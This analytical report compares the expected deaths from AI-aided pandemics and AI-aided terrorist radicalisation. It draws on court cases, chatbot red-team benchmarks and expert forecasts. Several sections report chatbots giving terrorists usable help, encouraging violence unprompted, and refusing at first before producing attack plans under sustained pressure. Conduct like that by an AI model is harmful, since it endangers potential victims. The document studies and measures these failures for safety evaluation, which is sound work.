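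The eight-month gap makes it less likely that ChatGPT's replies on the banned account were the decisive influence, because the user had plenty of time to drop the idea or be influenced by something else. But the gap doesn't rule out an effect, since beliefs can outlast the conversations that formed them.

It is also unclear whether operational help made any difference. People have carried out school shootings for decades without AI, and the main things a shooter needs are a gun and the will to use it. A chatbot could still have helped with timing or tactics, but anyone who claims it increased the death toll would have to identify the advice that did so.

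The case is much better evidence about monitoring. OpenAI argued that monitoring could replace a persuasion threshold, at least for influence operations. In this case, its monitoring found one dangerous person in a private conversation, and the company had to decide whether to tell anyone. That decision is difficult when a detector flags thousands of harmless people, because the police can't visit all of them. But a recommendation from the company's own safety staff should count for more than an automated flag.

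### Jonathan Gavalas and the lawsuit against Google

The closest case to a chatbot giving someone a violent purpose involves Google's Gemini. On 29 September 2025, Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old man from Florida, drove 90 minutes to a storage facility near Miami's airport, armed and wearing tactical gear. According to Ingram's *The Handler Was the App*, Gavalas was waiting for a truck he believed was carrying a robot body for Gemini. He attacked nobody that night and died by suicide a few days later.

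Gavalas's father has sued Google, alleging that Gemini drew his son into this story over weeks of conversation and sent him on the armed mission. Google disputes that Gemini caused what happened. It says the chatbot told Gavalas it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis line.

Gavalas went to the facility with weapons, and he had been talking to Gemini. The claim that Gemini gave him the violent purpose is still only an allegation. Plaintiffs in their lawsuits and companies in their public statements quote the messages that support their own case. A court could learn much more from the complete log, especially whether violence first came up in a message from Gavalas or from Gemini.

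If Gemini raised violence first, Google could still reply that nearly all users would have laughed at the idea and that a delusion made Gavalas take it seriously. That would be a weak defence, because something that affects only vulnerable people can still be a cause of what they do, and a company with hundreds of millions of users should expect some of them to be vulnerable. But Google's point would matter for estimating how often such a case could occur.

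The case also doesn't fit the usual definition of radicalisation well, because Gavalas had no known ideological cause. A test for extremist ideas alone would miss a case like his. If the allegation is true, the chatbot changed his intentions without giving him a political cause, which is a reason to test whether chatbots encourage violence rather than whether they promote particular beliefs.

### How Tech Against Terrorism scores chatbots

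Court cases come years after the conversations, so several groups have posed as attackers to see how chatbots respond. Tech Against Terrorism published the first edition of its benchmark in July 2026. Its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* describes the benchmark as independent and self-funded.

In the first edition, researchers sent almost 2,400 requests to 27 models, about 90 to each. They based the requests on real terrorism cases and covered bombs, mass-casualty attacks, propaganda, radicalisation and CBRN weapons. Each request was a single message with no follow-up. About a third of the responses gave usable help (32%, according to DW). ICCT later described this as a third of the models rather than a third of the responses.

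The researchers recorded whether a model refused completely, judged whether its answer went beyond what an ordinary web search would find, and weighted answers by how dangerous the help was. Some responses began with a refusal or a warning and then supplied everything the user had asked for. The researchers called this "hedged compliance" and did not count it as a refusal. In one set of results, 57% of responses were refusals and another 15% were hedged compliance, so a program that searched only for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would have made the models look much safer than they were.

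LBC's *AI chatbots pose 'national security threat', warns expert* reports that, among the four best-known chatbots, Claude scored 98 out of 100, Gemini 90, ChatGPT 86 and Grok 83. But the researchers used a paid, more advanced version of Claude and the lightest consumer setting of the other three, so part of Claude's lead may reflect that choice. The scores are fair evidence about the versions tested but a poor basis for ranking the companies.

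The much larger second edition followed in October 2026. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that the researchers tested 162 models with 627 questions and ranked 134 of them. Only two passed, both made by Anthropic. According to McElroy (2026), in *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks*, 81 models gave a complete answer and 51 gave useful advice. With the two that passed, these add up to 134, which suggests that each model was grouped by its worst answer. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) describes the result as three in five models failing.

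If one complete answer is enough to fail, the number of questions matters a great deal. Take a model that refuses 99.9% of dangerous requests, with each request independent of the others. Its chance of giving at least one answer is about 9% over 90 questions and 47% over 627:

1 − 0.999⁹⁰ ≈ 0.09

1 − 0.999⁶²⁷ ≈ 0.47

A strict rule makes some sense for terrorism, because an attacker may need only one good answer. But it groups a model that gave one harmful answer with one that answers everything. The researchers partly correct for this by also reporting that 41 models gave at least four responses that a terrorist could use without further information.

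The three-in-five figure also doesn't describe the chatbots that most people use, because it counts a little-known model the same as one with hundreds of millions of users, and because the sample includes modified copies of open-weight models, which answer dangerous requests far more often than the originals.

How often models answered depended on the purpose the user gave. Real attackers will probably hide their purpose, so a test needs requests with innocent-sounding explanations. But 24 models gave a complete answer even to a user who said he was a terrorist and intended to cause mass harm, so their developers can't blame a clever prompt.

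### The test with accounts of 13-year-olds

In March 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN published a test of ten popular chatbots. The testers used accounts that posed as 13-year-old boys. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* says they used 18 scenarios, including school shootings, religious bombings and assassinations.

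Eight of the ten chatbots regularly helped. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time, and only Claude reliably tried to discourage the user. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Meta AI helped in almost every interaction, and that Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases without being asked to.

The researchers recorded whether a chatbot refused a request and also whether it discouraged or encouraged the user. A chatbot can decline to recommend a weapon and still agree that a politician deserves to die, or it can give the location of an office while urging the user to get help. Giving practical help and encouraging violence are separate failures, and only encouragement bears directly on the user's motive.

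Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* describes the results as striking but limited in scope and statistical rigour. The criticism is fair, since the testers collected just over 700 responses, or about 70 for each chatbot. For a chatbot that helped in half of its responses, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way, and probably wider because several responses came from the same scenario. A sample of this size can separate a chatbot that nearly always helps from one that rarely does, but it can't reliably rank those in the middle.

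The companies mainly replied that the results were already out of date. Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problem, and Google and OpenAI said they had released newer models since the test. Tests of chatbots do become outdated quickly, and this one may well have, but the replies don't show that the newer models behave better. Someone would have to repeat the test to find out, and outsiders can't repeat it exactly unless the company keeps the old version available for comparison.

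### Why a refusal score doesn't measure uplift

Tech Against Terrorism says that about a third of the responses in its first edition gave a would-be attacker "usable uplift", a judgement it made from the text of the responses. The biology trials measured uplift by comparing people who had AI with people who didn't. Nobody in the terrorism tests attempted a task with the chatbot's answers, so the tests can't show that anyone would have done better with them.

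*Guardrails Under Test*, which reports the benchmark's pilot, distinguishes capability from willingness. A model's capability limits how much help it can give, while its safeguards and disposition determine how much it actually gives. A refusal score mostly measures willingness.

A model that answers only two of 100 dangerous questions, but gives advice that would otherwise require a specialist, could be much more dangerous than one that answers 60 by repeating what is in any encyclopaedia, even though the second has by far the worse refusal score. Tech Against Terrorism tries to allow for this with its comparison to web search and its weights for severity. These adjustments make its score more informative than a simple count of refusals, but they still depend on someone's opinion of how useful an answer would be.

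A refusal score can exaggerate the danger because even a complete answer may be of little use. The answer could contain errors that a beginner might not notice. In the largest laboratory trial, models that had done very well on virology questions made little measurable difference to beginners' success. An attacker with a knife or a car may not need technical advice at all.

It can also understate the danger, because real attackers don't give up after one message. In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported a test in which its investigators posed as ordinary users and kept trying to get help from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The Bulgarian news report *Федерални агенти на САЩ са получили помощ от водещите AI чатботове* says that all four chatbots refused at first but produced attack plans within 12 hours. Two gave information for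 a bombing and the other two for attacks on the electricity grid.

The office didn't reveal which chatbot had helped with which attack. Claude was one of the four, though only weeks earlier two Anthropic models had been the only ones to pass Tech Against Terrorism's test. The versions may have differed. Even if they didn't, the two results are compatible, because a model can refuse nearly all one-off requests and still help someone who spends a day trying to get its help.

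The government test doesn't measure uplift either. Its investigators received plans with targets, times and methods, but didn't compare them with plans that similar people had written without AI. RAND made that comparison for biological attacks in 2024 and found no measurable difference. Researchers could do the same for conventional attacks by having experts grade written plans, but like RAND's study, this would assess only plans on paper, which are far from actual attacks.

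These scores also don't measure how often a model refuses harmless questions. A model could get a perfect score by refusing every question about terrorism, chemistry or guns, including those from historians, novelists and frightened parents. For a fair assessment, testers should add harmless questions on the same subjects and report how many the model refuses. OpenAI published a similar figure for its biology monitor when it disclosed how much of the flagged material was acceptable.

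### What the evidence says about measuring radicalisation

A developer that leaves radicalisation out of its framework could argue that the risk is too vague to measure. The cases and tests partly support this argument, since they give no estimate of how many people become violent because of a chatbot. ICCT selected its twelve incidents because they involved operational use of chatbots, so they can't provide that estimate. In the three cases that have attracted the most attention, the chatbot's influence on motive is uncertain, undocumented or disputed.

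What a chatbot writes to a potential extremist is much easier to measure. Testers have already checked three kinds of behaviour:

- **Helping a recruiter:** the second edition of Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark asked how to radicalise another person gradually. This is operational help for the recruiter, but someone else's radicalisation is the harm.
- **Encouraging violence:** the test with the 13-year-olds' accounts counted the occasions on which a chatbot urged violence without a request.
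- **Discouraging violence:** the same test recorded whether a chatbot tried to change the user's mind.

None of these requires defining extreme beliefs, because testers who disagree about immigration can still agree that a chatbot shouldn't call a murder plan wise. The Elevate benchmark, which Digital Public Square is developing with the Christchurch Call Foundation, extends this approach to conversations with users who have a grievance.

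The slow reinforcement of a lawful grievance, as with the lonely man, is harder to test for. A tester may find no single dangerous reply in the man's first hundred conversations. Long conversations with simulated users could still reveal the problem if testers recorded whether the chatbot disagreed less often over time.

Developers usually set thresholds for capability, which suits biology better than radicalisation. Chail's chatbot companion needed very little skill to encourage him, so a threshold for persuasive ability could have missed it. A limit on behaviour would work better, and a company could require that its model encourage violence in no more than 1 in 10,000 scripted conversations, much as xAI sets a maximum rate for answering restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The exact number would be somewhat arbitrary, as are many of the thresholds for weapons.

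Biological risk is still easier to measure, because a chatbot's poor score on a test of whether it encourages violence is weaker evidence about the number of attacks than a high success rate in the laboratory would be. Any forecast of violence from radicalisation therefore deserves less confidence, and radicalisation may deserve a lower priority. The behaviour is still worth testing, since a developer has good reason to fix a chatbot that praises murder plans without knowing how many murders would follow.

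Outside groups have done most of the published testing, and they can't make a company act on the results. GNET (2026) notes that the EU's AI Office can demand access to models and impose fines, but terrorism isn't one of the specific AI risks it governs. Publicity has had some effect, if Meta really did fix the problem that CNN's testers found.

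## Expected deaths from AI-aided pandemics and AI-aided terrorism

Based on the largest expert forecast so far, AI-aided pandemics would probably cause more extra deaths than AI-aided radicalisation. The difference could be small or enormous, depending mainly on how many people a typical pandemic would kill.

### What biosecurity experts forecast

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, says in its summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, that the experts included faculty from leading molecular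 biology laboratories and researchers at think tanks. Most had a doctorate, and 59% had experience of both biosecurity and laboratory work.

The participants then said how their answer would change if AI gained certain abilities. These are the median expert's answers:

| Assumption | Yearly probability |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| A model matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
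| AI has enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI has enabled half of non-experts to do this, but safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers. The 0.4% should be compared with the 1.25%, because the experts didn't estimate how safeguards would change the 1.5%.

The safeguards would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds in that scenario. Under them, developers would keep the parameters of their best models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. Major economies would require companies that sell made-to-order DNA to check their customers and orders. AI developers can't impose that requirement, so the forecast doesn't show that their own safeguards would be enough.

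Most participants thought that no model would match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, this means the median expert should now put the risk at 1.5%, but that figure is better read as a forecast for a world in which models can also guide a beginner through laboratory work. The experts may have assumed that a model with such a score could do this, and the largest trial found no clear sign of it.

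The event is also broader than terrorism. Parry, Williams and colleagues explain in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that a later survey by the institute counted accidental lab leaks as human-caused too.

### The rise in terrorism that would match it

The ability to match the virologists adds 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk. Multiplying this by the smallest epidemic that counts gives:

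(1.5% − 0.3%) × 100,000 = 1,200 extra expected deaths a year

This is an average over many years, in most of which nobody would die.

The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* records 5,582 deaths from terrorism in 2025, the lowest total since 2007. The 1,200 expected deaths from AI-aided pandemics are about 21% of that total, so the ranking would reverse if AI radicalised enough people to raise terrorism deaths by more than 21%.

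The 21% depends on two uncertain numbers:

| Case | Added yearly probability | Deaths per pandemic | Extra expected deaths a year | Ranking reverses if terrorism deaths rise by more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum toll | 1.2 points | 100,000 | 1,200 | 21% |
| Probability ten times lower | 0.12 points | 100,000 | 120 | 2% |
| Toll ten times higher | 1.2 points | 1 million | 12,000 | 215% |
| Probability ten times lower and toll ten times higher | 0.12 points | 1 million | 1,200 | 21% |
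| Average toll from past epidemics | 1.2 points | 2.5 million | 30,000 | 537% |

If the pandemic is ten times less likely and ten times deadlier, expected deaths stay the same and the ranking still reverses at 21%. But the forecast becomes much harder to check, because AI would cause an extra pandemic about once in 830 years instead of once in 83.

The last row is the most realistic of the five if the experts' probabilities are right, because 100,000 deaths is only the minimum. Righetti (2025) derived the 2.5 million figure from the history of natural epidemics, in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. His average includes epidemics with as few as 10,000 deaths, so it is probably a little low for this purpose.

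### Whether radicalisation could cause such a rise

A 21% rise in terrorism deaths worldwide would be hard to tell apart from normal variation. These deaths fell by 28% between 2024 and 2025 for reasons that have little to do with AI.

But the deaths are concentrated in places where chatbots are unlikely to be the main cause. The Institute for Economics & Peace found that only 1% of them occurred outside countries affected by conflict. In sub-Saharan Africa, 71% of recruits to extremist groups said that abuses by state security forces had finally prompted them to join. The case of the lonely man and his chatbot fits best in the West, where alienation and isolation matter more, but terrorists killed only 57 people there in 2025.

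If AI radicalised people only in the West, terrorism deaths there would have to rise from 57 to more than 1,250 a year to match even the minimum toll. At the worldwide average of 1.8 deaths per attack, that would take about 670 extra attacks a year, compared with the 52 terrorist incidents the West had in 2024. Governments would almost certainly notice such an increase. The known attacks in which anyone used a chatbot have killed just over 70 people worldwide, far fewer than the increase would require.

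If the chatbot in the earlier example made 1,000 of its 100 million users violent, and each carried out one attack of average deadliness, they would kill 1,800 people, which is more than 1,200. But security services in the West foiled 68% of plots by adults between 2022 and 2025, and 97% of those involving a minor. At the adult rate, about 320 attacks would succeed and kill roughly 580 people. Reaching 1,200 deaths would take about 2,100 would-be attackers a year, or fewer if most acted alone, because lone attackers succeed more often than groups. At the average pandemic toll of 2.5 million, it would take more than 50,000 a year. Nobody knows how many people chatbots radicalise.

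The index doesn't count murders without a political, religious or similar motive, which would exclude many school shootings. A chatbot could therefore push people into killing without adding to the total. Counting those deaths would make the ranking somewhat easier to reverse, but probably not at the higher pandemic tolls.

### Nine deaths in fifty years

Righetti cites a count of nine deaths from biological terrorist attacks between 1970 and 2019, which seems to contradict the experts' concern. Terrorists of all kinds killed more than nine people on an average day in 2025.

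Five of the nine died in 2001, when someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations. Investigators concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a government scientist who worked on anthrax. He already had skills that AI might one day give to others, yet his attack killed fewer people than many shootings.

Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, and its sarin attack in Tokyo killed 13 people. The cult also tried to make and spray botulinum toxin, a biological poison, but failed, possibly because its production wasn't sterile.

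Aum had the money and the intention to build these weapons, but it made basic technical mistakes. A sceptic can reasonably conclude that such weapons are too difficult for terrorists and will remain so. Aum may instead have lacked mainly skill, which AI might supply. If a model could have corrected Aum's mistakes, the cult's record would be a poor guide to what a similar group could do now.

Fifty years without a deliberate epidemic are also too few to rule out the experts' forecast. If the yearly chance of one had been 0.3% throughout, the chance of seeing none would have been 86%. Even at a yearly chance of 1.5%, it would have been 47%.

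Past attacks are a poor guide to the worst case because none of them used a disease that spreads between people. Sarin and anthrax harm only the people exposed to them, so the toll depends on how much the attacker makes and how well he spreads it. The anthrax letters held about five grams. A US government office estimated in 1993 that 100 kilograms released from an aircraft over Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people. That is 20,000 times the amount in the letters, and Righetti thinks only a fairly well-resourced group could produce it.

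A contagious disease can kill people far from where it was released. The sizes of past epidemics are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few enormous ones account for most of the deaths, so an average over a quiet period can greatly underestimate expected deaths. Terrorism has the same problem to a lesser degree. The deadliest attack of 2025 killed 120 people, while the deadliest of 2023 killed more than 1,100. No conventional attack has come close to the 15 million or more deaths from COVID-19.

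### A formula that includes both risks

Radicalisation and help with weapons can contribute to the same attack. Their effects multiply, because expected deaths equal the number of people who intend an attack, times each person's chance of success, times the deaths per successful attack. Suppose a type of attack would cause 1,000 expected deaths a year without AI. If AI doubles the number of people who want to carry it out, the total rises to 2,000. If AI instead makes each of them five times as likely to succeed, the total rises to 5,000. If AI does both, the total rises to 10,000. That is an increase of 9,000, while the two separate increases add up to 5,000.

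Righetti uses a more detailed formula to estimate the risk of an epidemic caused by one person or a group of up to five. He multiplies six factors:

- the number of people with a given level of training
- the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory
- the share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles, such as avoiding the police
- the share who would try in a given year, which he calls the radicalisation rate
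- the chance that an attack causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths
- the number of deaths in such an epidemic

Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could carry out such an attack today, but that so few would want to that the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.15%. In his main AI scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus and helps them plan an attack. This raises the number of capable people to 981,000, the yearly chance of an epidemic to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed his work, and their median estimate for the same scenario was lower, at 8,000 deaths. Terrorism deaths would have to rise by 215% from their 2025 total to match Righetti's increase, and by 107% to match the reviewers'.

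These results aren't fully independent of the 2025 study, because Righetti co-wrote it and his reviewers saw his reasoning before giving their own figures. They also leave out state weapons programmes and larger groups such as Aum. Still, the comparison is useful because a model built step by step gives an estimate of the same order of magnitude as experts gave when asked directly.

Righetti finds the radicalisation rate especially hard to estimate. For science and engineering graduates, he estimates 0.03 attempts per million people per year, with a plausible range of 0.003 to 0.3. He bases his estimates partly on comparisons with other rare crimes, such as attempts to assassinate US presidents. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year when he raises only these graduates' laboratory success rate, from 1% to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raises only their radicalisation rate, to one attempt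 per million. When he raises both, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

A company that cared only about pandemics would therefore still have reason to care about radicalisation. Better help with weapons could also lead more people to want to attack, even if nobody persuades them. Righetti doubles the graduates' radicalisation rate in his AI scenario because people may be more willing to try something that has become easier.

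Most radicalisation wouldn't increase the number of people who want a pandemic. A man who comes to hate one minority might attack a place of worship, but a contagious virus would also kill his family and the people he thinks he is defending. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person. The people most likely to want a pandemic are those who want nearly everyone dead, such as members of some doomsday cults or extremists who think human life should end. Spreading these views would increase the number of people who might use AI to cause a pandemic, so a developer worried mainly about pandemics should check above all whether its model ever encourages them.

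### How reliable the experts are

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review, describes existing studies of AI and biological risk as nascent and often speculative. If that is right, the experts may have put a precise-looking number on a vague worry.

Parry and colleagues partly tested this by asking 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues before they were released. The median forecast was that 27% of beginners with AI would complete the three central tasks, but only 5% did. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median of 40%, and superforecasters were the most accurate, with 16%.

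The forecasters overestimated how much AI would help, but the participants in the 2025 study underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a written test. Both errors suggest a poor understanding of the models' abilities, though only the overestimate is a reason to lower the estimated risk.

After seeing the trial results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change was reasonable because the trial tested only one step towards an attack. The forecasters also estimated the risk if a later trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed. Their median rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, an increase of 0.4 points, compared with 1.2 points if the risk had also risen fivefold. At 2.5 million deaths per pandemic, 0.4 points is 10,000 extra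 expected deaths a year. Terrorism deaths would have to rise by 179% to match that.

The forecasts varied widely around the medians. In the first survey, a quarter of forecasters put the yearly chance of an outbreak at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times higher. An earlier tournament produced similar gaps. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, superforecasters put the chance that an engineered pathogen would wipe out humanity at 0.01%, while experts on biological risk put it at 1%.

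Debate did little to narrow the differences between forecasts in that tournament. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. In the later survey, forecasts moved closer together after people saw the trial results and one another's answers. More trials could therefore make the probabilities more useful, though they can't measure how many people would want to start a pandemic.

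Nobody appears to have published a comparable forecast for radicalisation, and the weapons forecast is itself doubtful. The Forecasting Research Institute could ask the same people how many more terrorism deaths chatbots will cause by 2028. Their answers would also be uncertain, but they would show whether experts think a rise of 21%, or 537%, is at all likely.

### Very small probabilities of very large tolls

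A calculation of expected deaths can give great weight to an event that almost certainly won't happen. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calculates yearly risks from forecasts in the earlier tournament. The superforecasters' answers imply a yearly chance of about 0.04% up to 2030 that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of the world's population. One per cent is about 80 million people, so that is about 32,000 expected deaths a year.

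If AI raised this chance from 0.04% to 0.0415%, it would add 1,200 expected deaths, the same number as a 21% rise in terrorism would add. No forecaster can distinguish between those two probabilities, but the difference could determine which risk ranks higher.

The ranking in this comparison doesn't depend entirely on such extreme cases, though. Righetti finds that excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers most estimates of the average toll to between 400,000 and 1.1 million. If AI raises the yearly probability of an epidemic by 1.2 percentage points, as the experts estimate, that still means 4,800 to 13,200 extra deaths a year. Terrorism deaths would have to rise by 86% to 236% to match that. A yearly risk of about 1% is also well within the range people insure against.

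A comparison that relies on extreme cases has to include them for both risks. If AI propaganda raised the yearly chance of a war that kills 10 million people by 0.012 percentage points, that would also add 1,200 expected deaths a year. This would be an effect of mass persuasion more than of radicalising individuals, and nobody has estimated its probability step by step, as Righetti has for an epidemic. But treating a missing estimate as zero would make the ranking depend on which risk researchers had happened to study.

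### Harm that accumulates slowly

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that frameworks built around single catastrophic events, such as biological attacks, neglect harm that AI is already doing and long-term damage such as weaker democratic norms. They list persuasion and manipulation alongside CBRN weapons among the risks that could become intolerable.

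The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related distinction between decisive and accumulative existential risks from AI. A decisive catastrophe is a single overwhelming event, while an accumulative one results from many smaller harms, including manipulation and the loss of public trust, that gradually weaken a society until it can no longer withstand a shock. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) mentions this distinction and describes CBRN misuse as having a direct path from a capable model to mass injury. It is easier to set a threshold for such a path than for a slow decline with many causes.

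The objection is strong against rules that count only large incidents, such as California's 50-victim threshold, but weaker against this calculation, which includes every terrorism death, however small the attack.

Counting only deaths leaves out fear, repression and damage to democracy, which may be the main harms of mass persuasion. But a pandemic also closes schools and businesses and leaves many survivors ill, so including other kinds of harm wouldn't necessarily move persuasion up the ranking.

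The International AI Safety Report 2026 treats manipulation as a separate form of malicious use from biological and chemical weapons. It notes that developers added safeguards because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices develop such weapons. It also finds that AI can change people's beliefs in experiments, but that documented real-world use for manipulation isn't yet widespread. Estimating deaths from either finding would require further assumptions.

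Slow damage can also make a pandemic deadlier. If years of AI propaganda taught people to distrust health officials, more of them might refuse a vaccine or ignore advice to stay at home. Mass persuasion would then raise the number of deaths per success in the joint formula, even if it made no one violent.
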